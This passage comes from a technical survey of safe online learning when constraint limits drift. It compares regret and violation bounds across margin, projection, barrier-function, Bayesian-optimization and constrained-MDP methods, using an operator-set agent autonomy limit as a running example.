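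The distance term is needed even though $g_t^+$ already penalizes unsafe actions, because a constraint can rise very slowly outside the safe set. In Supantha and Sinha's counterexample, every round has the loss $(x-\tfrac12)^2$ and the constraint $0.2x \le 0$ on the interval from −1 to 1. The sum $f_t + g_t^+$ has its minimum at 0.4, which is unsafe. A learner that converges to it violates the constraint by 0.08 per round, for a total of 800 after 10,000 rounds. The distance penalty moves the minimum to 0.

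The method also works for some constraint functions that aren't convex, as long as the set of actions below any constraint value is convex. But it needs to be given the whole safe set after each round to find the nearest safe action.

### When the best safe action moves too much

The path length $P^*$ grows whenever the best safe action moves, even if the safe set doesn't change. If the limit is always 0.4 but the loss changes so that the best safe action alternates between 0 and 0.4, then $P^*$ is about $0.4T$ and the violation bound is uninformative.

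Gradient descent with small steps also violates the constraint on the five repeating limits from the earlier sections (0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6), even though 0.4 is safe in every round. The best safe action in each round is the limit itself, so $P^*$ is $0.16T$. The surrogate's slope is −1 after a safe round and +2 after an unsafe one, so gradient descent settles near 0.5. There it breaks the limit of 0.4 in one round out of five, for a total violation of about $0.02T$.

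The fixed penalty's total violation comes to 200 after 10,000 rounds and 20,000 after a million. On the same limits, the growing penalty of Sinha and Vaze (2024) produced totals of about 2,500 and 37,000. The fixed penalty reacts much sooner, but its violation grows in proportion to $T$, so the growing penalty eventually has the lower total.

Supantha and Sinha's second method is *projection-free*. It returns to a penalty that grows with the running violation, using the quadratic potential and the regret decomposition from the third section, with a moving comparator in place of the fixed one. It needs only the slopes of the loss and constraint functions at the action taken, and its bounds are

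$$\text{regret } O\big((1+P(u))\sqrt{T}\big), \qquad \text{violation } O\big(T^{3/4} + \sqrt{(1+P_{\min})\,T}\big),$$

up to a factor of order $\log\log T$. Here $P_{\min}$ is the *shortest safe path*, the smallest path length of any safe sequence, and it ignores the losses entirely. In both examples above it is zero, because the comparator can stay at 0.4. The violation bound is then of order $T^{3/4}$.

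The drawbacks of this method are that its violation bound never falls below order $T^{3/4}$ and its regret bound grows in proportion to the path length rather than its square root.

### What it is worth to know the path length

Abdullah, Elayoubi and colleagues (2026) show in *Dynamic Optimistic Constrained OCO with Memory via Delay Equivalence* that knowing the comparator's path length $P$ removes both drawbacks. If each action affects only its own round, they obtain regret of order $\sqrt{(1+P)T}$ and violation of order $\sqrt{(1+P)T}\log T$. If $P$ is unknown, their worst-case bounds are the same as those of the projection-free method.

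Running several copies with different guesses worked for step sizes, but it doesn't work for the weight on violations. That weight is part of the surrogate loss, so copies with different weights would minimize different functions, and their losses couldn't be compared. One weight therefore has to work for every path length, and a cautious choice increases either regret or violation.

Abdullah and colleagues' algorithm can also use predictions of the next loss and constraint, without relying on their accuracy. If the predictions are perfect, the regret is bounded by a constant, but the violation bound is still of order $\sqrt{T}$ when the path length is unknown and $\log T$ when it is known. An agent that knew the predictions were perfect could avoid all violations by choosing from the predicted safe set, so they list this gap as a limitation. They also assume that the environment fixes all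 losses and limits in advance, whereas Supantha and Sinha allow an operator to change the limits in response to the agent's actions.

### How much movement is too much?

The table shows the bounds for three path lengths, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In the violation columns, $P$ stands for $P^*$ under the distance penalty and for $P_{\min}$ under the projection-free method. The last two columns give the distance penalty's violation bound for a million rounds.

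| Path length $P$ | Distance penalty: regret and violation | Projection-free: regret | Projection-free: violation | Total at $T = 10^6$ | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| $\sqrt{T}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $T$ | $T^{3/4}$ | 31,600 | 0.03 |
| $T$ | $T$ | $T^{3/2}$ | $T$ | 1,000,000 | 1 |

For longer paths, the average violation under the distance penalty is on the order of the square root of the average movement. If the best safe action moves by 0.01 per round, the bound allows an average violation of about 0.1. The bound drops to 0.01 only if the movement falls to 0.0001 per round.

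A modified version of the coin-flip example shows how much violation is unavoidable. Suppose the safe set is determined by a coin flip only once every $L$ rounds. The expected violation in the first round of each block is at least 0.1, as before. The shortest safe path also grows by 0.1 per flip on average, because it moves by 0.2 whenever the outcome changes, which happens at half of the flips. No algorithm can therefore guarantee a total violation much smaller than the length of the shortest safe path. With a million rounds and $L = 1{,}000$, that length and the lower bound on expected violation are both about 100, whereas the upper bounds in this section are in the thousands or higher.

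If the losses didn't matter, an algorithm could come close to this lower limit. Supantha and Sinha point to *convex body chasing*, which is the nested problem from the last section, except that the sets don't have to shrink. In $d$ dimensions, a known algorithm travels at most about $\min(d, \sqrt{d\log T})$ times as far as necessary. If an agent plays that algorithm's positions one round late, similar to the delayed version of Frugal, its total violation is on the order of the same factor times the length of the shortest safe path.

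The larger bounds arise because the algorithm must also keep regret low. Nobody has shown whether the gap is unavoidable or only reflects how the bounds were proved, and Supantha and Sinha leave joint lower bounds on regret and violation as an open problem.

Path length is also a flawed measure. *When Is Tracking Affordable?* notes that it can be large even if the comparator stays within a small region. If the safe set alternates between $x \le 0.49$ and $x \ge 0.51$, the shortest safe path has length $0.02T$ and the distance-penalty bound is at least of order $0.14T$, but an agent that stays at 0.5 has a total violation of only $0.01T$.

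### Constraint variation as an alternative

Constraint variation, $V_g$, adds up the largest change in the constraint function between consecutive rounds. It gives a simple bound on violation. Let the learner take a gradient step on the loss and then project onto the latest safe set it has seen:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{X_t}\big(x_t - \eta\nabla f_t(x_t)\big).$$

The new action satisfies $g_t(x_{t+1}) \le 0$. The next constraint function differs from $g_t$ by at most $\Delta_t$ at any action, so the violation in round $t+1$ is at most $\Delta_t$. Total violation is therefore at most $V_g + GD$, where $GD$ covers the first round. The regret proof for a moving comparator still works because $u_t$ lies in $X_t$, so the projection never moves the learner further from $u_t$. With a step size tuned to the path length, regret is of order $\sqrt{(1+P(u))T}$, even if no action is safe in every round.

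Wang, Yan and Liu (2024), in *Doubly-Bounded Queue for Constrained Online Learning*, prove bounds of the same orders for a method that replaces the projection with a heavy penalty. The penalty weight is at least proportional to $T$, so the learner almost always satisfies the most recently observed limit. For a fixed limit, the total violation is bounded by a constant. They present this as an improvement on Sinha and Vaze's bound of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$, but it is an improvement only if $V_g$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}\log T$.

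Their main experiment with changing limits doesn't test this bound, because it draws new constraints at random every round, which makes $V_g$ grow in proportion to $T$. The method still had over 40% less violation than the algorithm of Guo and colleagues at a similar loss. This is evidence that the algorithm works well, but not that $V_g$ is useful.

$V_g$ is most useful when drift is slow. Suppose the autonomy limit rises or falls by 0.0001 each round for a million rounds. Then $V_g$ is about 100, and the projecting agent's total violation is at most about 101. The distance-penalty bound is about 10,000 before constants, because $P^*$ is also about 100.

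Supantha and Sinha object that $V_g$ can grow in proportion to $T$ in very simple problems, such as constraints that alternate between two functions. One example is the first section's limit that alternates between 0.4 and 0.8, where the shortest safe path has length zero. $V_g$ can grow this way even when the safe set stays fixed. The functions $x - 0.4$ and $\tfrac12(x - 0.4)$ have the same safe set, but alternating between them adds 0.3 to $V_g$ every round. In this second example, a learner that projects onto the latest safe set would commit no violations after the first round.

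Neither measure captures whether the movement is predictable. If the safe set strictly alternates between $x \le 0.4$ and $x \ge 0.6$, the shortest safe path is $0.2T$, twice as long as under the coin flip. An agent can still stay safe after the first two rounds by obeying the limit from two rounds earlier. Every algorithm fails on the coin-flip sequence, even though the safe set moves less.

Constraint variation appeared in this field before the stronger results above. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Simultaneously Achieving Sublinear Regret and Constraint Violations for Online Convex Optimization*, showed that regret against the best safe action of each round and net violation are both sublinear whenever $P^*$ and $V_g$ are. They offered two settings:

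- Regret is of order $\max\{\sqrt{P^*T}, V_g\}$ and net violation of order $\max\{\sqrt{T}, V_g\}$.
- Regret is of order $\sqrt{P^*T}$ and net violation of order $\max\{T^{3/4}, V_g\}$.

An earlier method by Cao and Liu also made both totals sublinear, but the learner had to know the order of the path length in advance. Both results bound only the net violation.

### Drift with a known structure

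In *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds* (2026), Liu and colleagues derive separate bounds for limits that drift smoothly, switch occasionally or repeat. Their primal-dual algorithm slows the growth of its penalty weight when limits change quickly, resets the weight after an abrupt switch and reuses past weights when it detects a cycle. All their bounds assume a Slater margin, so they don't apply when no single action stays safe.

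The table compares their stated bounds with those for a gradient step followed by projection, ignoring constants. For smooth drift and switches, the projection bounds assume that one action stays safe throughout but do not require a margin. For a cycle of known length $k$, the learner runs $k$ copies of the projection method, one for each position in the cycle, so each copy faces a fixed limit.

| Kind of drift | Liu and colleagues: regret | Liu and colleagues: violation | Projection: regret | Projection: violation |
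|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, at most $\delta$ per round | $\sqrt{T} + \delta T$ | $\sqrt{\delta T} + \delta T$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | $1 + \delta T$ |
| $K$ switches | $\sqrt{KT} + K\log T$ | $\sqrt{KT}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | $1 + K$ |
| Cycle of fixed length $k$ | proportional to $T$ | proportional to $T$ | $\sqrt{kT}$ | $k$ |

Projection has better guarantees in all three cases, except for the constants under smooth drift. It also handles cycles that have no common safe action, because each copy only needs an action that is safe at its own position in the cycle. Both approaches require the learner to see the whole constraint function after each round, but projection takes more computation when the safe sets are complicated.

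For smooth drift, Liu and colleagues compare their bound with a general violation bound of order $T^{3/4}$. Their bound is tighter if the drift rate $\delta$ shrinks faster than $T^{-1/4}$, which is about 0.03 for a million rounds. To keep violation below order $\sqrt{T}$ over the same million rounds, $\delta$ must be below about 0.001.

The proofs also have problems. The regret proof for smooth drift contains a term of order $T^{3/4}$ that is missing from the stated bound. The paper also states that every algorithm must have a violation of order $\sqrt{KT}$ in the worst case with $K$ switches, but an agent that always plays 0 satisfies both constraints in its example, $x \le \tfrac12$ and $x \ge -\tfrac12$.

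The experiments are more encouraging. On artificial data, the algorithm reduced cumulative violation by 53–69% compared with a standard primal-dual method. In a scheduling problem based on the hourly electricity use of 20 customers, it identified the 24-hour cycle after 72 rounds. Violation fell from 163 to 77, while the loss rose by about 3%.

The gain was much smaller in a test with an electricity transformer, whose load limit drops from 0.7 to 0.3 during eight maintenance windows of 100 rounds each. Total violation fell only from 178 to 163. An agent that projected onto the latest limit would exceed it by at most 0.4 at the start of each window and then comply, so its total violation after the first round would be at most 3.2, but its loss during the windows would be higher.

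If the drift rate stays constant however long the system runs, the guarantee $\delta T$ grows in proportion to $T$, and an average that tends to zero is no longer a realistic goal. Regret bounds for gradually changing losses aren't sublinear either, so *Accelerated Proximal Gradient Method for Non-Strongly Convex Time-Varying Optimization* bounds the gap to the optimum in each round instead of the sum of these gaps.

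## When can every single round be kept safe?

The projecting agent in the last section goes up to the latest limit, so any fall in the limit puts it over. If the agent knows the drift rate $\delta$ in advance, it can stop $\delta$ short of the latest limit to leave room for the largest possible fall. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy, 2025) uses this idea to prove the first regret bounds with no violation in any round for convex constraints that can tighten as well as loosen.

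### One round of drift as a margin

After round $t$, their simplest algorithm picks the action that would have been best in that round under a slightly stricter limit:

$$x_{t+1} = \arg\min_{x \in X} f_t(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_t(x) + \delta \le 0.$$

This action is safe in the next round because

$$g_{t+1}(x_{t+1}) \le g_t(x_{t+1}) + \delta \le 0.$$

The first inequality holds because the constraint function changes by at most $\delta$ at any action, and the second is the rule. Neither step uses the losses or convexity, so any way of choosing from the stricter set is safe, and the choice affects only the regret.

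The method needs three things, besides seeing the whole constraint function after each round:

1. The learner must know $\delta$, or at least an upper limit on it, in advance.
2. It must know a safe action for the first round, before it has seen any constraint.
3. The safe sets must never become too thin. In every round, some action must satisfy the constraint by a margin $\rho$ of at least $\delta$, or the stricter set is empty.

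The action with that margin may differ from round to round, so the method doesn't require one action that is safe in every round. Suppose the agent's autonomy must stay within 0.1 of a target that climbs from 0.2 to 0.8 in steps of 0.001. No single level is safe throughout, but in each round the target itself has a margin of 0.1, and an agent that stays within 0.099 of the latest target it has seen never breaks the limit. The coin flip in the last section moves the constraint function by up to 1, far more than its margin, so the stricter set is empty in that case.

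### What the caution costs

Hamoud and colleagues measure regret against the best safe action of each round. Let $V_f$ be the sum over rounds of the largest change in the loss function, and let $V_g$ be the same sum for the constraints. They set $V_g$ to its maximum, $\delta T$, and their bounds depend on $V = V_f + V_g$. The last column below ignores constants and assumes a fixed loss and $\delta = 0.001$, so $V = 10$.

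| Losses | Algorithm | Regret | Value at $T = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | simple | $\sqrt{VT}$ | 316 |
| Strongly convex | efficient | $\sqrt{VT}$ | 316 |
| Convex | simple | $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 1,000 |
| Convex | efficient | $V^{1/7}T^{6/7}$ | 3,700 |

For the simple algorithm, the proof compares the learner's action with the best safe action. The two solve nearly the same problem: the loss is one round old and the limit is slightly stricter. If the losses curve upward at a rate of at least $\mu$, the distance between the two actions is at most

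$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\mu}\left(\text{change in the loss} + \tfrac{GD}{\rho}\,\delta\right)}.$$

The factor $GD/\rho$ bounds how much loss the learner could save per unit of extra room under the limit, and it grows as the safe sets get thinner. Hamoud and colleagues use the same factor for the stricter problem, where the remaining margin is $\rho - \delta$, so their constants are accurate only if $\delta$ is much smaller than $\rho$. Multiplying the distances by $G$ and adding them up gives the $\sqrt{VT}$ bound.

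Losses that are convex but not strongly convex may be flat, and then a tiny change in the problem can move the best action a long way. Adding an artificial curvature $\mu$ to every loss remedies this. The curved losses have a regret bound of order $\sqrt{VT/\mu}$, and the added curvature adds about $\mu T$ to the regret. Setting $\mu = (V/T)^{1/3}$ balances the two terms.

### A cheaper way to stay inside

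The simple algorithm solves a constrained optimization problem in every round, while the efficient one does so only once, at the start. After that, it puts a weight $\lambda$ on the constraint and chooses the action that minimizes $f_t(x) + \lambda g_t(x)$ over $X$, which is a much easier problem. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the action further inside the safe set.

By the same two-line proof, the next action is safe if the new price keeps it at least $\delta$ inside the latest limit. The algorithm first checks whether the old price would do so. If it would, the price may fall, but only by a small step, because a larger one could let the action drift back out. If not, the price must rise by a step large enough to guarantee that margin. The smallest safe step up is larger than the largest safe step down, so no constant step size works.

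The large step can make the agent much more cautious than it needs to be. Suppose the agent's loss is $\tfrac12(1-x)^2$ and its limit never falls below 0.4. The formulas then allow a step size of at most 1 when the dual variable falls and require at least 50 when it rises. If the limit drops by 0.001, the agent cuts its autonomy by 0.05, when 0.001 would have been enough. It returns to the right level one round later. This sensitivity also explains the weak bound for convex losses. As the artificial curvature $\mu$ shrinks, the efficient algorithm's bound grows like $\mu^{-5/2}$, compared with $\mu^{-1/2}$ for the simple algorithm.

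### Constant drift makes regret linear

Under a constant $\delta$, every bound in the table is proportional to $T$. With a fixed loss, the average regret per round is of order $\sqrt{\delta}$ for strongly convex losses, $\delta^{1/3}$ for the simple algorithm on convex losses and $\delta^{1/7}$ for the efficient one. Ignoring constants, getting these down to 0.01 requires $\delta$ to be at most $10^{-4}$, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-14}$, respectively.

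Hamoud and colleagues leave lower bounds to future work, but the autonomy example gives one for this case. A learner that must be safe under every possible drift can never play above $c_{t-1} - \delta$, because the limit might fall by the full $\delta$. If the limit never moves, the learner still loses at least $\delta$ in every round after the first. When the possible drift per round is constant, any algorithm that guarantees safety in every round therefore has linear regret.

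The agent needs a smaller margin if it checks the limit more often. If the limit can move by up to 0.001 per hour and the agent checks it every six minutes, a margin of 0.0001 is enough.

### The autonomy example with a known drift rate

Let $\delta = 0.001$ and $T = 10{,}000$, and suppose the limit never falls below 0.001. After the first round, the agent plays $x_t = c_{t-1} - \delta$ and never breaks the limit. The best safe action is $c_t$, so the total loss from caution is

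$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (c_t - x_t) = c_T - x_1 + (T-1)\,\delta \le 1 + 10 = 11.$$

The sum simplifies because the rises and falls of the limit cancel, leaving only its first and last values. The average cost is about 0.001 per round, far below the general bounds in the table.

Without the margin, the agent's regret would be at most 1, but its total violation could reach about 5. Liu and colleagues have a term of order $\delta T$ in their violation bound, and the margin moves that term to the regret.

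### When the true drift is 0.003

Now suppose the agent keeps its margin of 0.001, but the limit alternates between 0.500 and 0.503. After a round at 0.503, the agent plays 0.502 and the limit falls to 0.500, so the agent exceeds the limit by 0.002. This happens every second round, so after 10,000 rounds the agent has broken the limit about 5,000 times, with a total violation of about 10.

Each violation is small, since it can't exceed the true change minus the assumed $\delta$. But an error of 0.002 in one parameter has raised the share of unsafe rounds from zero to half. The agent's regret is still about 10, so the problem can't be detected from its performance. A margin of 0.003 would have prevented every violation, with regret of at most 31.

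The agent can do much better by widening its margin to the largest change it has seen so far. It then breaks the limit only when a change exceeds the previous largest, and only by the excess. These excesses add up to at most the largest change that ever occurs. In this example, the agent would break the limit only once, by 0.002. This works when drift is somewhat faster than expected, but a single large jump would leave the agent with a huge margin for the rest of the deployment, possibly with no action that satisfies it.

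### Limits that only loosen

If the safe set can only expand, an action that is safe once stays safe, so the learner needs neither a margin nor a value for $\delta$. In the autonomy example, the agent that copies the last limit has no violations after the first round, and its regret is at most 1. In more dimensions, the last section's projecting learner also has no violations after the first round, and it keeps its regret bound of order $\sqrt{(1+P)T}$ for a comparator with path length $P$.

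*Safe Online Convex Optimization with First-order Feedback* (Hutchinson and Alizadeh, 2024) gets the same order of regret with much less information. The learner receives only the constraint's value and slope at the action it has just taken. The method also assumes that the constraint function curves upward at a rate between two known bounds. The lower bound gives a ball that contains the safe set, and the upper bound gives a ball inside it.

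The learner runs gradient descent on the outer ball, which leads it toward target actions that have low loss but may be unsafe. In each round, it moves toward the target only as far as the inner ball allows and plays the resulting action. If the larger curvature bound is $\kappa$ times the smaller, the learner always covers at least $1/\kappa$ of the distance to the target. With a fixed constraint, regret is at most $\kappa GD\sqrt{T}$, which is $\kappa$ times the standard bound for a known safe set.

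For expanding sets, the method also needs the value and slope of the *next* round's constraint, a small amount of foresight that the usual game doesn't allow. It needs the path length to set its step size, and it doesn't cover the autonomy example's straight-line limit, which has no curvature. For fixed constraints, Hutchinson and Alizadeh (2025), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps*, later kept every round safe with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ by following each gradient step on the loss with a step on the constraint.

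### Changes that shrink over time

*Online Learning under Adversarial Nonlinear Constraints* (Kolev, Martius and Muehlebach, 2023) assumes that the limits change by at most order $1/t$ in round $t$. The limits need not converge, because these changes can add up to order $\log T$ over $T$ rounds. A limit on a running average, such as the average load since deployment, is a natural example because each new round has less effect on the average.

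Their learner receives a limit's value and slope only when it has reached or broken that limit. It achieves regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ against the best fixed action in the final safe set. The violation in round $t$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt{t}$, so violations get smaller over time but may never stop. For a linear constraint with slope 1 and safe actions within distance 1 of the origin, the explicit bound is about $265/\sqrt{t}$, which falls below 0.1 only after about seven million rounds.

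Kolev and colleagues also need a restrictive geometric condition. In the autonomy example, once an agent at 0.5 has reached or broken a limit, no later limit can be above 0.5. An operator who tightens the rules after an incident and later relaxes them would often break this condition.

In a simulated game, two players each spread their effort over 100 options, subject to ten shared resource limits. Over 4,000 rounds, the largest violation shrank at about the predicted rate. The share of limits the learner broke fell quickly but then leveled off at 20%, so small violations can remain frequent even when the per-round bound tends to zero.

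A learner that sees the whole constraint function can avoid these violations by keeping a margin that shrinks at the same rate as the drift. If the limit in the autonomy example changes by at most $1/t$ after round $t$, the agent can stay $1/t$ below the last limit, or play 0 when that is impossible. If its first action is safe, it never breaks the limit, and its total loss from caution is at most about 11 after 10,000 rounds and 15 after a million.

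### Barrier functions for moving safe sets

Control engineers have a similar method for machines that sense the boundary while they move. A *barrier function* $h(s,t)$ measures how far the machine's state $s$ is from danger at time $t$. It is positive inside the safe set and zero on the boundary, so it has the opposite sign to $g_t$. Let $U$ be the set of commands that the machine can carry out. *Distance-Certified Safe Control in Unknown Environments via Spatio-Temporal Composition of Gaussian Processes* (2026) gives the condition for a moving safe set, which in its simplest form is

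$$\max_{u \in U}\left[\frac{\partial h}{\partial t} + \nabla_s h \cdot \dot s(s,u)\right] \ge -k\,h(s,t).$$

Here $\dot s(s,u)$ is the velocity of the state under command $u$, and $k$ is a positive constant. The expression in brackets is the total rate at which $h$ changes. If the controller always picks a command that satisfies the inequality, $h$ falls no faster than $k$ times its current value. It therefore never falls below $h(s_0,0)\,e^{-kt}$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, so a machine that starts inside the safe set never leaves it.

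The first term is the effect of the boundary's motion. In *Obstacle Avoidance for Unicycle-Modelled Mobile Robots with Time-varying Control Barrier Functions* (2023), it comes from the obstacle's velocity and is zero when the obstacle is stationary.

Suppose a person walks toward a robot at 1.5 meters per second, and the robot must keep a minimum distance from them. Let $h$ be the current distance minus that minimum, in meters. With $k = 1$ per second, the robot must back away at 0.5 meters per second or faster when $h = 1$, and at 1.5 meters per second or faster when $h = 0$. If the condition left out the person's speed, the robot could stand still at $h = 0$ while the person came closer than the minimum distance.

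The maximum over $U$ accounts for the limits on actuation. If the robot can back away at no more than 1 meter per second, no command satisfies the condition once the gap is below 0.5 meters. Then $h$ is not a valid barrier function for this robot, and the proof gives no guarantee. A wider starting gap would only delay the problem, since the person is faster.

The margin method is closely related. Applied to the autonomy example in steps of one round, with $k = 1$, the barrier condition becomes

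$$x_{t+1} - x_t \le (c_{t+1} - c_t) + (c_t - x_t).$$

The agent doesn't know the next change $c_{t+1} - c_t$ when it acts. Replacing this change with the worst case, $-\delta$, gives $x_{t+1} \le c_t - \delta$, which is the margin rule. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a similar worst-case condition for disturbances that push the machine itself.

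A less cautious option is to estimate the boundary's speed. In one simulation from *Decoupled Design of Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions via Equivariances* (2025), the controller receives only the obstacles' current positions and estimates their speed by comparing these with past positions. The estimate lags whenever an obstacle accelerates, so safety again depends on a limit on how quickly the obstacles' motion can change.

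Sankaranarayanan, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments*, tested a barrier-function filter on a four-legged robot in underground tunnels. The robot's safety zone is an ellipse that turns with its body, so the limits on its position change as it rotates, even among fixed obstacles. Each point in a laser scan produces a barrier function. The filter merges these into one smooth function and picks the permitted velocity closest to the planned one. Merging them keeps the calculation fast enough to repeat at every control step.

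Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report reliable operation in narrow corridors, with moving obstacles and after sudden errors in the robot's estimate of its own position. But their boundary-speed term covers only the robot's rotation, because they derive it for stationary obstacles. The proof therefore doesn't cover the tests with moving obstacles, but those tests are evidence that frequent scans work well in practice.

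### Safe experiments when the limits move

*Bayesian optimization* tunes a system by experiment. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to estimate the result of every untried setting, with an uncertainty for each estimate. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) lists 57 papers that applied the basic method to hardware and treats safe exploration and time-varying problems as separate extensions.

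Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, combine the two extensions in an algorithm called TVSafeOpt. It builds on SafeOpt, a method for fixed limits that starts from a few settings known to be safe and gradually adds others. In TVSafeOpt, the model also gives less weight to older measurements. A new setting $x'$ counts as safe if some setting $x$ from the previous safe set satisfies

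$$b_t(x) + G\,\|x - x'\| + L_t \le 0,$$

where $b_t(x)$ is a cautious upper estimate of the constraint at $x$ and $L_t$ is the most that the constraint can change before the next round. This is the margin rule with two additions, one for measurement error and one for the distance to an untried setting. Suppose an agent at autonomy 0.3 measures that it is 0.15 below its limit, give or take 0.02, and the limit can move by 0.01. It may then try levels up to 0.42.

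TVSafeOpt guarantees, with a probability the operator chooses in advance, that every setting in its safe set is safe in every round. This guarantee requires correct values for $G$ and $L_t$, and a constraint function that fits the statistical model. If no setting passes the test, the algorithm stops, so the operator needs a separate fallback. Li and colleagues prove that TVSafeOpt finds nearly optimal settings only for periods when the rewards and limits stop changing.

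Li and colleagues first tested TVSafeOpt on an artificial problem in which the safe region is a disc that moves back and forth by its own radius every 50 rounds. The starting point becomes unsafe along the way, but SafeOpt keeps classifying it as safe because it never removes a setting from its safe set. At the three times that Li and colleagues show, all the settings that TVSafeOpt classified as safe were safe. Its regret was 77.3% lower than SafeOpt's.

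The second test simulated a station with three gas compressors that must meet changing demand using as little power as possible. The table gives TVSafeOpt's results relative to SafeOpt and to a standard approach that replaces the compressors' curved operating limits with straight lines.

| Measure | Compared with SafeOpt | Compared with straight-line limits |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe settings in the set considered safe | 73.9% fewer | 97.6% fewer |
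| Share of the truly safe region covered | 40.0% lower | 61.4% lower |
| Regret | 74.9% higher | 208.1% higher |

As with the margin method, the extra safety came with higher regret. Some settings were still unsafe, although the theorem guarantees that, with high probability, none will be. A likely reason is that Li and colleagues found $G$ and $L_t$ hard to estimate in practice. Their implementation notes describe a version that drops both terms and relies only on the statistical model's uncertainty, so it lacks the known limit on drift that the safety proof needs.

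## What changes when actions affect future states?

In the repeated game, an unsafe action affects only its own round. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent's actions also change the situation it faces next, so an early mistake can leave it with no safe action later, even if the limit never moves.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

The standard model is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP):

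- **States and actions.** The agent is always in one of $S$ states and picks one of $A$ actions.
- **Transitions.** The state and the action determine the probability of each next state.
- **Episodes.** The agent acts for $H$ steps and then starts again. An episode replaces the round, so $T$ now counts episodes.
- **Reward and cost.** Each step brings a reward and a cost. The expected total cost of an episode must stay at or below a threshold $\alpha$.

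Before each episode, the agent chooses a *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Let $q(s,a)$ be the expected number of times per episode that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The constraint function is then

$$g_t(q) = \sum_{s,a} c_t(s,a)\,q(s,a) - \alpha,$$

where $c_t$ is the cost in episode $t$. This function is linear in $q$, as is the expected reward, and the possible vectors $q$ form a convex set. With fixed transitions, a CMDP is therefore the earlier game with $q$ in place of the action $x$. The new difficulty is that the agent usually doesn't know the transitions, so it doesn't know which vectors $q$ are possible. It also usually sees rewards and costs only for the steps it took.

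### How one choice can rule out later safety

The model above limits the total cost of an episode. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, limit the cost of every step instead, and find the safe actions by working backward:

1. In the last step, an action is safe if its cost is within the limit.
2. A state is safe if it has at least one safe action.
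3. In earlier steps, an action is safe if its cost is within the limit *and* every state it might lead to is safe.

Suppose an agent can start a database update or postpone it, and each step may cause at most 0.5 hours of expected downtime. Neither choice causes any downtime in the first step, but one update in ten gets stuck. Finishing a stuck update causes 0.7 hours of expected downtime, and rolling it back causes 0.6. Starting the update is unsafe because, if it gets stuck, the agent can't avoid exceeding the limit by at least 0.1 hours.

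If the limit rises to 0.6, rolling back and starting the update both become safe. But if an agent starts the update under the looser limit, the update gets stuck, and the limit then returns to 0.5, the agent has no safe action left.

The margin method from the last section can prevent this, but the margin has to grow with the number of steps since the latest observation. If the limit can fall by $\delta$ per step, an agent that knows the transitions and costs can lower the limit by $k\delta$ for the $k$th step after that observation, then work backward as before. With $\delta = 0.01$, the fiftieth step needs a margin of 0.5.

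### The impossibility carries over

A CMDP with one state and one-step episodes is a repeated game, so CMDPs include the two-by-two game of Mannor and colleagues. Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, note that the impossibility already holds in this single-state case. It therefore applies to CMDPs whenever costs can change arbitrarily.

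Their own algorithm instead keeps net violation at order $\sqrt{T}$ and earns at least $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the best reward possible *without any limits*, up to a term of order $\sqrt{T}$. This is the same fraction as in Castiglioni and colleagues' guarantee, because the earlier blending calculation also applies to a policy that ignores the limits. However, the margin $\rho$ is harder to achieve here, because a single policy must stay at least $\rho$ below the limit in every episode, in every state and for every action it might take.

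### Competing with a policy that is safe in every episode

Another option is to require the comparator to obey the limit in every episode, as the common safe action does. In *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025) prove bounds on regret and cumulative violation of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, against this comparator without needing a Slater margin.

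Their algorithm uses the exponential penalty of Sinha and Vaze. To handle unknown transitions, it considers every transition model consistent with the data so far and chooses $q$ from the vectors possible under at least one of them. This keeps the comparator available with high probability, and more data brings the agent's estimates closer to the true transitions. The transitions must stay fixed, the rewards must come from a fixed distribution, and the agent must see the entire cost function after each episode.

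Zhu and colleagues report that violation grew roughly like $\sqrt{T}$ in a simulation with five states, three actions and five steps. But they describe the changing costs as drawn independently each episode from seven values symmetric around zero, with a threshold of zero. Under that description, every policy has a positive expected violation in every episode, as in the earlier coin-flip example, so total violation should grow in proportion to $T$. The simulation is therefore weak evidence for the theorem.

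### Periodic restarts

The best safe policy may also change from episode to episode. Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, compare the agent with the best safe policy of each episode and allow rewards, costs and transitions all to drift. They assume a known *variation budget* $B$, which limits the total episode-to-episode change in all three and so extends the constraint variation $V_g$ to the whole environment. Their bounds also depend on how much the best policy changes, a quantity similar to a path length.

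Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Every $L$ episodes, make all actions equally likely again and clear the current value estimates.
2. Before each episode, shift probability toward actions with a high estimated reward and a low estimated cost, using a penalty weight to combine the two.
3. Run the episode and record the rewards, costs and transitions.
4. Raise the penalty weight if the estimated cost is above the threshold. Otherwise let it fall.
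5. Estimate the value of each action again, with a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried. Discard the old data every $W$ episodes and use only what has come in since.

The penalty weight is not reset, so the agent keeps some memory of past violations.

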